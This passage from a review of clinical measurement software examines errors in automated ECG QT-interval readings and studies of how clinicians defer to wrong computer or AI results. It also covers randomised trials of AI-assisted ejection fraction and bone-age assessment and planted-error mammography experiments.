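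An unnoticed error could also affect treatment directly. SafeBeat Rx has an optional function that suggests doses of heart-rhythm drugs, including dofetilide and sotalol, which lengthen the QT interval. The suggestions follow the drugs' labels, and the company classes the function as separate from the medical device. If a drug's dose depends on QTc, an error of 20 ms near a cut-off could change the suggested dose.

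## How clinicians use the ECG printout

Along with the tracing and the QTc, the doctor who reads the 74-year-old woman's ECG typically sees the heart rate, the QRS duration and other measurements. Beside them are diagnostic statements such as "sinus rhythm" or "prolonged QT", often with an overall verdict of "normal ECG" or "abnormal ECG". One program produces both the measurements, which are analysis-stage output, and the statements, which are decision-stage output, and the reader sees them together.

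GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician's Guide* (2019) describes one of the most widely used of these programs. 12SL dates from 1980, and from 1982 an ECG machine could use it to print an interpretation at the bedside in less than ten seconds. The program measures the tracing, then applies rules to the measurements to choose its statements. 12SL is an assistive device, because the physician may confirm, edit or delete the interpretation, and the guide warns that a qualified physician must review every analysis.

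Because the statements depend on the measurements, they cannot independently confirm them. If the software places the end of the T wave too early, the measured QT interval is too short, and the program may not print "prolonged QT" even when the interval is prolonged. A doctor who sees a normal number and no warning may think that two findings agree, when both come from the same mistake. Emergency Medicine Cases' *ECG Computer Interpretation Errors* adds that computers label only the abnormalities they measure and do not take the patient into account.

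### A long QTc without the words "prolonged QT"

The measurements and diagnostic statements on a printout can also be inconsistent. Garg and Lehmann (2013), in *Prolonged QT Interval Diagnosis Suppression by a Widely Used Computerized ECG Analysis System*, described ECGs on which the software measured a long QTc but omitted the diagnosis. A reader who checked only the statements would miss the abnormal value listed among the measurements.

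Some systems deliberately suppress the "prolonged QT" statement when the heart rate is above 100 beats a minute, which Waddell-Smith, Gow and Skinner call misleading for people who rely on automatic reports (*How to measure a QT interval*, 2017). The likely reason for the rule is that Bazett's formula makes QTc too long at fast heart rates. Without it, the machine would print "prolonged QT" for many patients who merely had a fast heart rate. GE's guide has a chapter on suppressed statements, and its title gives the purpose as increased specificity.

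Two invented patients show what the rule gains and loses. Both have a heart rate of 110.

| | QT (ms) | QTc by Bazett (ms) | QTc by Fridericia (ms) | "Prolonged QT" printed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 360 | 487 | 441 | No |
| Second patient | 420 | 569 | 514 | No |

The rule prevents a probable false alarm for the first patient. The second patient's QTc is above 500 ms by either formula, but the statements might include only a fast heart rate. Fever, pain and blood loss speed up the heart, so the rule applies to many of the sicker patients in a hospital.

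In the Riyadh study, 12SL left out the statement on about three-quarters of the long-QT recordings that the researchers checked, and heart rate alone can't explain this. *Prevalence and predictors of false positive QTc prolongation by the automated measurement* reports a mean heart rate of 86 for the 53 false alarms, with a standard deviation of 17.5. If the rates were normally distributed, only about a fifth would have been above 100. The program must also have omitted the statement for other reasons, or had a higher threshold for printing it than the researchers used.

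Suppression also failed to achieve its purpose there, since false alarms were about as common among ECGs with the statement as among those without it.

### Experiments with wrong computer readings

Researchers have given doctors incorrect computer interpretations of ECGs to test their effect. Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), in *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error*, ran a crossover trial in which 30 doctors in training, none of them cardiologists, read 23 ECGs, with the computer's interpretation in one period and without it in the other. Graders who did not know which condition applied compared the doctors' answers with cardiologists' findings.

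| | Findings correct without computer reading | Findings correct with computer reading |
|---|---|---|
| Computer correct | 53.1% | 68.1% |
| Computer wrong | 56.7% | 48.3% |

Overall, the computer's readings raised the share of correct findings by about six percentage points. The share fell when the computer was wrong, but that drop could have been due to chance. The residents' errors were clearer evidence of the computer's influence. Residents made the same mistake as the computer 67.7% of the time when they saw its wrong reading, and 34.6% of the time when they did not. So about half of their agreement with wrong readings would probably have occurred anyway, because some ECGs mislead both people and computers.

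*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals in the Interpretation of the 12-lead Electrocardiogram* (Novotny, Bond and colleagues, 2017) describes a larger experiment, which compared 15 junior cardiology fellows with 15 fellows from other specialties, including oncology and gastroenterology, at a hospital in Brno. All regularly worked in its emergency department. Each fellow read the same 100 ECGs three times, at four-week intervals, for a total of 9,000 readings. In one phase, the ECGs had no proposed diagnosis. In another, each had a single proposal, and the researchers deliberately made half of these wrong. In the last phase, each had four proposals, one of them correct.

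Cardiology fellows accepted 89.6% of correct proposals and 30.7% of wrong ones. The other fellows accepted 87.5% of correct proposals and 42.3% of wrong ones. The difference between the groups on wrong proposals could have been due to chance. Both groups also showed some under-reliance, rejecting more than one in ten correct proposals.

*Automation bias in medicine* (Bond, Novotny and colleagues, 2018) analysed the same 9,000 readings and reported that a wrong automated diagnosis lowered accuracy by 43% among cardiology fellows and 59% among the other readers. The paper probably measured these falls from accuracy with a correct automated diagnosis, because the first article implies a much smaller fall from unaided reading. That article reports odds ratios, where the odds are the number of correct readings divided by the number of incorrect ones. The last column below converts these ratios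 into percentages, assuming that fellows read half of the ECGs correctly without help.

| Proposal on the ECG | Odds of a correct reading, relative to one wrong proposal | Accuracy if unaided accuracy is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One, wrong | 1.00 | 42% |
| None | 1.40 | 50% |
| Four, one of them correct | 4.43 | 76% |
| One, correct | 10.87 | 89% |

On these figures, a correct proposal helps much more than a wrong one harms. A program that was right only a fifth of the time would still raise the fellows' overall accuracy slightly. In Tsai and colleagues' experiment, the computer would need to be right about 36% of the time to improve accuracy. Both calculations assume that readers' trust stays the same however often the computer is right, and that all errors are equally serious, which they are not. The Brno fellows saw a wrong proposal on every second ECG, which could have made them wary. Clinicians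 who seldom notice errors by their machine may check it less. *Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?*, an article on automation bias, argues that more accurate systems may increase over-reliance for this reason.

Novotny and colleagues suggest printing several diagnoses, because a single one pulls the reader's judgement towards it. The evidence for this remedy is weaker than the odds ratio suggests. The correct diagnosis was always among the four proposed, which a real program cannot guarantee. All the fellows also saw the four proposals in the last phase, after they had already seen every ECG twice, although nobody had told them their results.

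Readers' confidence correlated only weakly with their accuracy (about 0.2), and Bond and colleagues found that the correlation fell further when the proposed diagnosis was wrong. Cardiology fellows were more confident than the other readers even when their readings were dangerously wrong. Doctors therefore can't safely rely on their own doubt to decide which printouts to check.

It is less clear who benefits most from the computer. EMOttawa's *Computer Based ECG Interpretation* (2021), written for emergency doctors, reports a trend in a few small studies: the computer helps experienced readers a lot, but it can mislead novices, who may also not recognise when it is helping. The Brno results only partly agree. Given a correct proposal, the fellows from other specialties were as accurate as the cardiology fellows, so they did recognise help. GE HealthCare's *The future of algorithms for ECG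 interpretation* also reports a study in which computer readings made non-cardiologists more accurate, efficient and confident, though the company has a commercial interest. Less experienced readers probably change their answers more, for better and for worse, so their accuracy depends more on whether the computer is right.

Wrong computer readings can affect treatment as well as interpretation. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave 105 residents a short case history and an ECG and asked them to choose how to manage the patient. The experiment used only one tracing, but according to Novotny and colleagues, the wrong computer reading affected how aggressively the residents treated the patient.

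The same problem occurs with real patients in Swedish primary care. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter in a Swedish primary health care setting* (2019) examined the ECGs of 988 patients to whom the software had attributed atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm disorder. The software was wrong in 89 of them. Physicians corrected most of these errors in the over-read, their review and correction of the machine's reading, but left 36 (40%) uncorrected. That is close to the rate at which the less specialised fellows in Brno accepted wrong proposals. Twelve patients received blood thinners they did not need.

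### How far this applies to measurements

All of these studies tested diagnostic statements. Novotny and colleagues removed the printed intervals from their ECGs to control the experiment, so their fellows never saw an incorrect QT interval. Long QT syndrome was only one of many diagnoses among the 14 tracings. The results apply most directly to the statement "prolonged QT" and to an incorrect statement of "normal ECG".

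A bare number could influence readers in a similar way. Where the T wave ends is often a matter of judgement, and a doctor who has just read "QT 410 ms" may be inclined to choose an endpoint that gives a value near 410. Checking an interval also takes more work than checking a diagnosis. An experienced reader can often dismiss a false report of atrial fibrillation at a glance, because the beats are regular and each has a P wave, but a 40 ms error in the QT interval is only one small square on standard ECG paper. This suggests clinicians would correct wrong intervals less often than wrong diagnoses.

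On the other hand, a measurement leaves more of the decision to the doctor than a diagnosis does. A QT interval that is 20 ms too long does no harm if the rate-corrected value stays well within the normal range, whereas a false diagnosis is wrong for every patient who receives it. The ECG experiments cannot show which effect is stronger. A direct test would give doctors the same tracings with correct, altered and missing QT values, and compare the doctors' own measurements and treatment decisions.

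### A QT interval of 374 ms that looked like 600

An ECG machine's interval measurements can be dangerously wrong. *Conventional computer ECG algorithm misses another potentially deadly abnormality*, a post by Meyers on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, describes a woman in her 70s who had felt faint on and off for several days and then lost consciousness three times within a few hours. Her heart rate in the emergency department was in the low 50s. The machine measured a QT interval of 374 ms and a QTc of 356 ms, but Meyers puts the true QT at more than 600 ms.

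The emergency physician agreed with the computer that the ECG had no significant abnormality and sent her home. She fainted several more times the next day and went to another hospital. The machine there measured the interval at 382 ms, but the physician noticed that it was long and did not trust the number. Her potassium and magnesium were normal. The doctors attributed the problem to amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that lengthens the QT interval, and stopped it. A few days later the interval was returning to normal, and she did not faint again.

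In a comment on the post dated October 2024, the ECG teacher Ken Grauer wrote that "the fault lies squarely with the clinician" who trusted the computer's measurement, not with the computer. He argued that these programs are usually accurate when an interval has a clear start and end, which this one lacked. He called the tracing one of the hardest he had seen for telling where the T and U waves begin and end. If an expert struggles to do that, he argued, nobody should expect the computer to do better, and the clinician should have recognised that its measurement was unusable.

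The tracing was hard to measure, which also counts in the first physician's favour. Grauer used several leads recorded at the same time to locate the end of the U wave, and few emergency doctors would have done that for an ECG that the machine had labelled normal. But the physician did not need an exact measurement to see that something was wrong. The machine's two values imply about 54 beats a minute, or 1,104 ms between beats. A QT interval of 374 ms would have ended about a third of the way to the next beat, but on the tracing the waves continued past the halfway point.

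Some of the gap may come from how the interval is defined. Meyers wonders whether to call it QT or QU, because a U wave appears to have merged with the T wave. Waddell-Smith and colleagues advise including a U wave if it merges with the T wave and is more than half as tall, and leaving out a smaller or separate one. Software that stopped at the end of the T wave would give a much shorter interval, which might explain the number, but a clinician would still need to know about the abnormal wave.

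Meyers also ran the first ECG through PMcardio, an app that uses a neural network. It gave a QT of 513 ms and a QTc of 493 ms, and flagged suspected long QT syndrome. The measurement was still almost 90 ms short of Meyers' own estimate, but the result would have warned the physician. This is a single tracing, chosen for the blog because the older software had failed on it, so it can't show that the app is more accurate in general.

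The physician in this case accepted both an interpretation of no significant abnormality and a wrong interval, so we cannot tell which was more persuasive. Such misses seem rare, since manual measurement confirmed almost all the normal automated results in Riyadh. But a normal reading should reassure a doctor less when the patient has fainted three times in a few hours.

### How well clinicians measure the QT interval

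Grauer's criticism assumes that a clinician who distrusts the machine can do better. Viskin, Rosovski and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Inaccurate electrocardiographic interpretation of long QT*. They sent the ECGs of two patients with long QT syndrome and two healthy women to 902 physicians in 12 countries: 25 leading experts on the QT interval, 106 specialists in heart-rhythm disorders, 329 other cardiologists and 442 physicians from other fields.

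For the patients with long QT syndrome, more than 80% of the rhythm specialists calculated the QTc correctly, but fewer than 50% of the cardiologists and fewer than 40% of the non-cardiologists did. The physicians also classified each of the four intervals as long or normal. All four answers were correct for 96% of the QT experts, 62% of the rhythm specialists, and fewer than 25% of the cardiologists and of the non-cardiologists. Someone guessing would get all four right about 6% of the time. Physicians often underestimated the QTc of the patients and overestimated that of the healthy women.

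The survey used only four ECGs and is more than 20 years old, but it shows that the accuracy of a manual measurement depends on who makes it. The physician in Riyadh who corrected 53 false alarms was trained in the method, and an electrophysiologist, a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, reviewed a tenth of the measurements. If a hospital told every junior doctor to override the machine's measurement, it could replace a fairly predictable overestimate with larger and less predictable errors.

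Experts have not settled on one method for measuring the QT interval. Waddell-Smith and colleagues report that two international registries of families with long QT syndrome mark the end of the T wave differently, and that the average QT interval is 454 ms in one and 494 ms in the other. Waddell-Smith and colleagues advise measuring leads II and V5 with the tangent method, taking the longer result and correcting it with Bazett's formula. If the value is borderline, they repeat the ECG, because the interval changes from minute to minute and day to day. They also look at the shape of the T wave, since an unusual shape can suggest an inherited disorder that would not be apparent from the interval alone.

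### Which tracings to check

The practical objection to Grauer is that busy staff cannot remeasure every ECG. Some specialists average their measurements over three to five beats at double the usual paper speed, which Waddell-Smith and colleagues describe as time-consuming and not always routine. Saving time is also one of the main reasons for using the software. GE's guide cites a review in which computer analysis cut experienced readers' time by up to 24–28%. A department that repeated every measurement by hand would lose that saving.

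If an emergency department records 100 ECGs a day and measuring a QTc by hand takes two minutes, measuring them all would take more than three hours. Measuring only those with a long automated QTc, 14% of the total in Riyadh, would take less than half an hour. However, that approach would have missed the woman in Meyers' case, whose printed QTc was 356 ms.

EMOttawa advises a practical compromise in which the doctor looks at the QT interval on the tracing first, then at the printed QTc, and considers measuring by hand if there is clinical concern. This order helps because a doctor who has already formed an impression is less likely to be anchored by the printed number. Fainting or a drug that lengthens the QT interval would be enough to justify concern.

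A common rule of thumb for the first look is that the T wave should end before the halfway point between two R peaks. The check takes seconds and would have caught Meyers' case, but it is crude. By Bazett's formula, a T wave that ends at the halfway point corresponds to a QTc of 500 ms at 60 beats a minute, 527 ms at 54 and only 408 ms at 90. The rule misses moderately long intervals at slow heart rates and flags many normal ones at fast rates. At 90 beats a minute, the 74-year-old woman's T wave could fail this test even if her QTc were normal.

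Hospitals can also make detection depend less on the individual reader. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, built an electronic system that warns physicians in every specialty when a patient's ECG shows a very long QTc. According to NEJM Clinician, the threshold was 500 ms, or 550 ms if the QRS complex was wide, and the heart rate had to be below 100 beats per minute. Over eight months, 1,145 of 52,579 patients (2.2%) met the criteria. In 470 of them, the ECG showed no other reason for the long interval, such as a pacemaker. Of this group, 19% died during an average follow-up of about seven months, compared with 5% of patients without a long QT.

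Those deaths show that the warning picked out very ill people, but not that it helped them, because severe illness can itself lengthen the QT interval. Another system has some evidence of benefit. Medical Xpress' *Computerized tool cuts risk of prolonged QTc interval* (2014) describes a study by Tisdale and colleagues of 1,200 patients admitted to cardiac care units before the hospital introduced computerised decision support and 1,200 admitted afterwards. The risk of a QTc above 500 ms, or a rise of at least 60 ms, was lower in the second group, although other changes in care over the same period could have contributed.

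A warning on a separate screen doesn't depend on the printout including a statement, but Mayo's heart-rate limit still excludes patients with fast heart rates. An alert based on the machine's QTc also repeats any error in that measurement. It would not have fired for Meyers' patient at either hospital, where only her fainting, her amiodarone and the shape of the waves on the tracing gave reason to check the interval.

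*Tell Me or Show Me* (Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues, 2025) evaluates forms of diagnostic support for ECG reading and uses eye tracking. For the QT interval, eye tracking could record whether a doctor looks at the end of the T wave before accepting the printed number.

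## Ejection fraction and bone age: randomised trials of machine measurement

Most of the experiments on brain volumes and ECGs used small sets of selected cases. Researchers have run larger trials on two other measurements, ejection fraction and bone age, that randomised whether the clinician saw a machine's value. Both measurements are outputs of the analysis stage.

Ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the left ventricle expels with each beat. If an ultrasound scan shows that the ventricle holds 120 mL when full and 48 mL after contracting, the ejection fraction is (120 − 48)/120, or 60%. Doctors use it to choose drugs and operations, and they consider an implantable defibrillator when it is 35% or lower.

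To measure it, a sonographer (the specialist who performs the scan) traces the inner wall of the chamber on one frame when it is full and on another when it is emptiest. The software cuts each outline into a stack of thin discs and adds up their volumes:

volume = sum of (π/4 × diameter² × thickness).

This calculation magnifies small tracing errors. If the outline of the emptied chamber is 3% too large in every direction, its volume is 9% too large and the calculated ejection fraction is 56% instead of 60%. Guidelines recommend measuring several heartbeats, but busy laboratories often trace only one or estimate the value by eye.

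Bone age describes how mature a child's skeleton is. A radiologist compares an X-ray of the left hand and wrist with standard images in an atlas and reports the age that matches best. An 8-year-old with a bone age of 10 is maturing early and probably has less growth left than other 8-year-olds. Doctors use bone age to assess growth and hormone disorders and to plan treatment for a curved spine.

### A blinded trial of ejection fraction

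He, Kwan and colleagues (2023), in *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, used 3,769 scans that Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles had recorded in the summer of 2019. They excluded 274 because the images were too poor for a sonographer to trace the ventricle. They randomly assigned the remaining 3,495 scans to two groups, with the cardiologist starting from an AI tracing in 1,740 cases and from a sonographer's tracing in 1,755.

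The AI program, EchoNet-Dynamic, was trained on 144,184 videos from Stanford and none from Cedars-Sinai. In earlier tests its mean absolute error was 4.1–6.0%, according to the European Society of Cardiology's *Artificial intelligence assessment of heart function is superior to sonographer assessment*. The 25 sonographers averaged 14 years' experience.

Ten cardiologists then read the scans. Each saw the whole scan with one tracing on it and did not know who or what had made the tracing. They could move the outline, and the reporting software then recalculated the ejection fraction. Some programs provide ejection fractions autonomously, but in this trial a cardiologist finalised every value.

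The program can trace every heartbeat in a video, which would have revealed the source of the tracing, so the researchers showed cardiologists only one traced beat in both groups. When asked after each scan to guess the source, the cardiologists were right for 32.3% of the scans, wrong for 24.2% and unsure about the rest. Bang's blinding index subtracts the wrong guesses from the right ones and divides by the total number of answers, so 0 is perfect blinding and 1 means that every guess was right. The index was 0.075 in one group and 0.088 in the other, well below 0.2, the limit researchers usually accept for good blinding.

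The table compares the two groups. Changes and differences are in percentage points of ejection fraction.

| | AI tracing first | Sonographer's tracing first |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist changed the value at all | 63.2% | 69.4% |
| Changed it by more than 5 points | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| Mean change | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Change crossed the 35% threshold | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Mean difference from the 2019 clinical report | 6.3 | 7.2 |
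| Median time the cardiologist took | 54 seconds | 64 seconds |

All of these differences were statistically significant. He and colleagues designed the trial to show that the AI was not worse than sonographers by more than a set margin, and it did better than them on the main measure, the rate of changes of more than 5 points. They expected such changes in about 5% of the AI group and 8% of the sonographer group. The actual rates were more than three times as high, so the cardiologists were not approving everything they saw.

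The AI had no advantage on the 648 scans with poor images, where the mean change was 4.2 points with an AI tracing and 4.3 with a sonographer's. The researchers had already removed the scans that sonographers could not trace. A hospital with many patients who are hard to scan might therefore see a smaller benefit than the trial's average.

### Better first values or more deference?

A cardiologist who makes fewer corrections may have received better values or may have given them too much weight. Suppose a cardiologist would measure 50% without help. If the first value is 54% and the cardiologist corrects it fully, the change is 4 points. If the first value is 58% and the cardiologist moves only halfway towards 50%, the change is also 4 points, but the final value is wrong by 4. In general,

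change = w × (own reading − first value),

where w is the weight that cardiologists give to their own reading, from 0 (they keep the first value) to 1 (they replace it). A correction rate reflects both parts of this product and cannot separate them.

Blinding keeps cardiologists from trusting a tracing more or less because the AI made it. On average, w should then be similar in the two groups, and the smaller changes in the AI group would mean that its first values were closer to what the cardiologists would have measured. But w could still differ, because blinding doesn't hide what a tracing looks like, and cardiologists might check a smooth outline less closely than a ragged one.

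The cardiologists showed no sign of trusting a tracing more when they thought the AI had made it. They changed AI tracings by an average of 3.6 points when they attributed them to the AI and 3.4 when they attributed them to a sonographer. Most of the AI's advantage came from scans whose source they could not guess, where the mean change was 1.9 points for AI tracings and 3.6 for sonographers'. But they guessed after finishing each reading, so making a large correction may have prompted them to guess.

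The 2019 clinical reports provide another check. For each scan, a cardiologist had finalised an ejection fraction without seeing either of the trial's tracings. The trial cardiologists' final values were slightly closer to these 2019 values in the AI group than in the other group. They should have been further away if the cardiologists had been accepting poor AI values, so this supports the view that the AI's first values were better.

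The same comparison suggests that cardiologists deferred to the first value in both groups. Their final values differed by an average of 3 to 4 points from the tracing they were given, but by 6 to 7 points from a colleague's earlier reading of the same scan. He et al. attribute this to anchoring, the influence of a starting value on a later judgement. The size of the effect is unknown because no cardiologist measured the scans without a starting tracing. Anchoring could explain part of the AI's benefit, since cardiologists who stay close to a more consistent starting value will produce more consistent final values, even if their own checking adds little.

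### Bone age in six American hospitals

*AI aids assessment of skeletal age on radiographs* (Ridley, 2021) describes a larger test of clinicians in their ordinary work, led by David Eng of Stanford University. It involved 93 radiologists at six centres, including children's hospitals in Boston, Cincinnati and Philadelphia. Eng's team randomly assigned examinations to be read with or without the AI's estimate, and the radiologists saw it for 792 examinations but not for the other 739. They could accept or change the estimate, and their reading was final. The team compared the bone age in each signed report with the average reading of four radiologists who worked without the AI.

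| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 5.95 months | 5.36 months |
| Error of more than 12 months | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| Error of more than 24 months | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Median reading time | 142 seconds | 102 seconds |

The average improvement was about 18 days of bone age. In an editorial on the trial, the radiologist David Rubin judged this too small to be likely to matter clinically, and added that a department with few such examinations would gain little from saving 40 seconds on each. The reduction in large errors is more valuable than the average improvement. Errors of more than two years, which could change a doctor's view of a child's growth, fell from about 13 examinations to 4.

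This trial was not blinded. Its registry entry, Stanford University's *Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-based Algorithm for Skeletal Age Assessment*, states that the radiologists would learn to recognise the estimate as the AI's. But the trial measured error against a panel that had not seen the AI's estimate, so radiologists who deferred to wrong estimates would have increased their own error. The main result in Los Angeles lacked this safeguard.

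With the AI, average error fell at five of the six centres and rose at the sixth, according to Radiology Business' *AI improves radiologists’ skeletal-age assessment accuracy while reducing interpretation times*. Ridley reports that radiologists at the sixth centre more often replaced an accurate AI estimate with a worse one. They were also more accurate than radiologists at the other centres. They may have had good reason to trust their own readings in general, but still have been wrong to override this program. A hospital therefore cannot assume it will get the average result.

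The averages combine examinations in which the AI was right with those in which it was wrong, so they do not show how often radiologists followed a bad estimate. Two examples from the group without AI show how its estimates could have harmed or helped. For one boy, the AI estimated 126 months and the panel 100.5, while the radiologist, who had not seen the AI's estimate, reported 105. Accepting the AI's value would have led to an error of more than two years. For one girl, the AI estimated 46 months and the panel 41, but the radiologist reported 69, so the AI could have prevented an error of more than two years. Across the whole trial, large errors were less common with AI, so any harm from following bad estimates was smaller than the benefit from good ones.

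### A later bone-age study, and software that users rarely correct

Chang, Chou and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence algorithm improves radiologists’ bone age assessment accuracy* (2025), measured the accuracy of the software alone and how often each reader disagreed with it, neither of which the American averages show. Six radiologists in Taiwan read the same 200 X-rays with and without an AI estimate, in four rounds of four weeks each. The reference was the mean reading of two experts.

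The radiologists' mean error fell from 0.74 years without the software's estimate to 0.46 with it, and the share of readings wrong by more than a year fell from about a quarter to 8.4%. The software's error alone was 0.26 years, so radiologists who saw its estimate closed a little more than half of the gap. As in the Oslo study of hippocampal volumes, readers did better with the software's result than without it, but worse than the software alone.

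Part of the software's lead may come from the choice of reference. The two experts who set the reference also appear to have labelled the local X-rays used to train the software, so it would have learned to imitate them in particular. Rubin noted more generally in his editorial that when the reference is a human reading, a study cannot show that a program is more accurate than people, because every departure from the human answer counts as an error.

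The two senior radiologists recorded disagreement with the software on 33% of their readings, the two mid-level radiologists on 20% and the two juniors on 11%. Chang and colleagues conclude that less experienced radiologists were more prone to automation bias, but their data show only that the juniors accepted the software's results more often. The junior who disagreed least often, on 18 of 200 X-rays, had the lowest error of all six radiologists (0.30 years), because the software was usually right. Accepting results that often would have led to larger errors with a less accurate program.

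Agreeing with the software did not always mean adopting its number, either. The other junior radiologist disagreed on only 27 X-rays but had a mean error of 0.60 years. If this radiologist had copied the software's estimate on the other 173, the errors on the 27 would have had to average at least 2.5 years, and the spread of errors reported in the article is too small for that. On some X-rays, the radiologist must have counted an estimate close to their own as agreement.

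Chang and colleagues report that the estimate improved accuracy by a year or more in 201 of 1,200 readings and worsened it by a year or more in 28, although their figures for the six radiologists add up to 21. One mid-level radiologist accounted for 12 of the worsened readings. The study included no planted errors, so it offers little evidence of what happens when the software is badly wrong.

Many radiologists rarely correct bone-age software in ordinary practice. Martin, Calder and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination*, cite a survey of users of BoneXpert, a program designed to replace the radiologist in this task. Of the respondents, 40% never changed its value and 43% changed it in fewer than 5% of cases. Most still looked at the X-ray, but mainly for signs of disease, so they may not have checked the bone age.

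These low rates could reflect either BoneXpert's accuracy or radiologists' deference to it, and nobody can tell which without independent readings of the same X-rays. BoneXpert does withhold its estimate when an X-ray falls outside the range it can handle, which should remove some of the worst errors before a radiologist sees them. The survey, *Autonomous artificial intelligence in pediatric radiology* (Thodberg, Thodberg and colleagues, 2022), also had answers from only 97 of the 282 radiologists approached, and its authors included staff of BoneXpert's maker.

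### Automated heart measurements in daily work

A newer trial tested automated heart measurement during live examinations rather than on stored scans. Sakamoto, Kagiyama and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-based Automated Echocardiographic Analysis and the Workflow of Sonographers*, studied four sonographers at a Tokyo hospital in early 2024. For each of 38 days, they randomly chose whether the sonographer in one examination booth would use Us2.ai, a commercial program that measures ejection fraction and many other features of the heart. The sonographers examined 585 patients, most of whom had normal or nearly normal hearts.

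With the program, an examination took 13.0 minutes instead of 14.3, and a sonographer completed 16.7 a day instead of 14.1. Measurements per examination rose from 25 to 85. Sonographers reported less mental fatigue, and the share of images that blinded reviewers rated excellent rose from 31% to 41%, perhaps because the sonographers had more time to obtain good views.

For nearly all of the measurements, the final report kept the program's value without significant change in more than 90% of cases. The main exception was the internal diameter of the contracted left ventricle, at 70.6%. Sakamoto and colleagues treat this as evidence that the program is accurate, but the sonographers may also have accepted some values without checking them closely. They knew which values came from the program, and nobody measured the same images independently. With 85 measurements in 13 minutes, they had at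 most about nine seconds for each, including scanning time. Most of the patients had healthy hearts, so the sonographers also had less reason to question a normal value. But they often corrected the ventricle's diameter, so they were checking at least some of the output.

Planting errors in the software's measurements would directly test how well clinicians check them, as researchers have done with other kinds of software. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a review for sonographers, no experiment has yet done this during live ultrasound scanning.

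*Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, a review by Heo, Lee and Chang (2026), describes two further difficulties for hospitals. In a 2025 study of 867 patients by Campbell and colleagues, automated software identified ejection fractions of 40% or less with an AUC of 0.96, but could report a value for only 61% of scans from handheld devices. In 2026, Szasz and colleagues compared commercial programs on 116 people and found significant differences between programs on six of ten measurements, although the programs varied no more than human readers did.

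### From agreement to treatment

The trials in Los Angeles and at the six American hospitals measured time and agreement with other readings. Neither tested whether patients received a more accurate diagnosis or better treatment, or lived longer. He and colleagues came closest by counting how often cardiologists' revisions crossed 35%, the threshold for considering a defibrillator. Cardiologists moved the AI's values across that threshold less often, but the trial did not show which patients would have benefited from the device. The patients had also had their scans and reports years before the trial.

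Comparing measurements with what later happened to patients avoids relying on human readings as the standard. Heo and colleagues cite a study by Merin and colleagues of 731 people in hospital. Standard heart measurements predicted death about equally well whether software or human experts had made them, with AUCs of 0.67 and 0.66. The software did better only when the researchers added strain, a measure of how much the heart muscle deforms as it contracts, which raised the AUC to 0.73. The software measured strain automatically, but the human readers had not routinely measured it. The researchers excluded 18% of the scans, partly because of poor images.

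Evidence about treatment is beginning to appear. In *The effect of AI-assisted bedside echocardiography on inpatient care* (2026), doctors who were not heart-ultrasound specialists used a program that helped them obtain and interpret images at the bedside. Heo and colleagues report that, among 281 patients at one hospital, care changed for 32% with the program and 20% without it. The researchers allocated patients by period instead of at random, and the doctors knew when they were using AI, so other differences between the periods could have contributed. Care can change for the worse if, for instance, a wrongly low ejection fraction leads a doctor to start a heart-failure drug that the patient does not need.

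## Experiments that gave readers wrong results

The ejection-fraction and bone-age trials provide little evidence about how clinicians respond to a bad value, because the software was usually right and a copied estimate looks the same as an independent one. Agreement does not show that the value was correct either, because the reader and the AI can both be wrong, as *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) points out.

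Researchers can use planted errors to test whether readers defer to the software or agree with it independently. They choose cases with a known answer, make the software's output wrong in some of them, and count how many readers give the same wrong answer. They also need readings made without the software, because people make mistakes unaided. In an invented example, 100 radiologists look at a scan of a healthy hippocampus and 20 call it shrunken. Another 100 see the same scan with a false result that puts its volume at the 4th percentile, and 45 call it shrunken. The false result probably caused about 25 of those 45 mistakes, and the rest would have happened anyway.

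### False categories on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment of this kind outside ECG reading. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging. Categories 1 and 2 indicate benign findings, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 suggest cancer.

With each mammogram, the researchers showed the radiologists a category they had chosen themselves, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The categories were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct category. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by RSNA, the radiology society that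 published the study.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the AI category was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, the three groups did almost equally well, so a hospital that looked only at such cases could not tell its beginners from radiologists with more than 15 years' experience. On the 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion, an inexperienced radiologist gave the correct category for about two and a very experienced one for five or six. Suggestions that were too high also shifted the inexperienced radiologists' answers further from the correct category than those of the other two groups.

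The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the gap between the columns combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, and these figures cannot separate the two. If inexperienced radiologists would have been right 60% of the time unaided, for example, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 40.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, since the AI system was simulated. The system's 30% error rate on the main set was also high, which raises the same doubt as in the Brno ECG experiment. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that a set of cases with unusually many cancers may make readers more vigilant than they are in routine screening.

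### Biased models and false aneurysms

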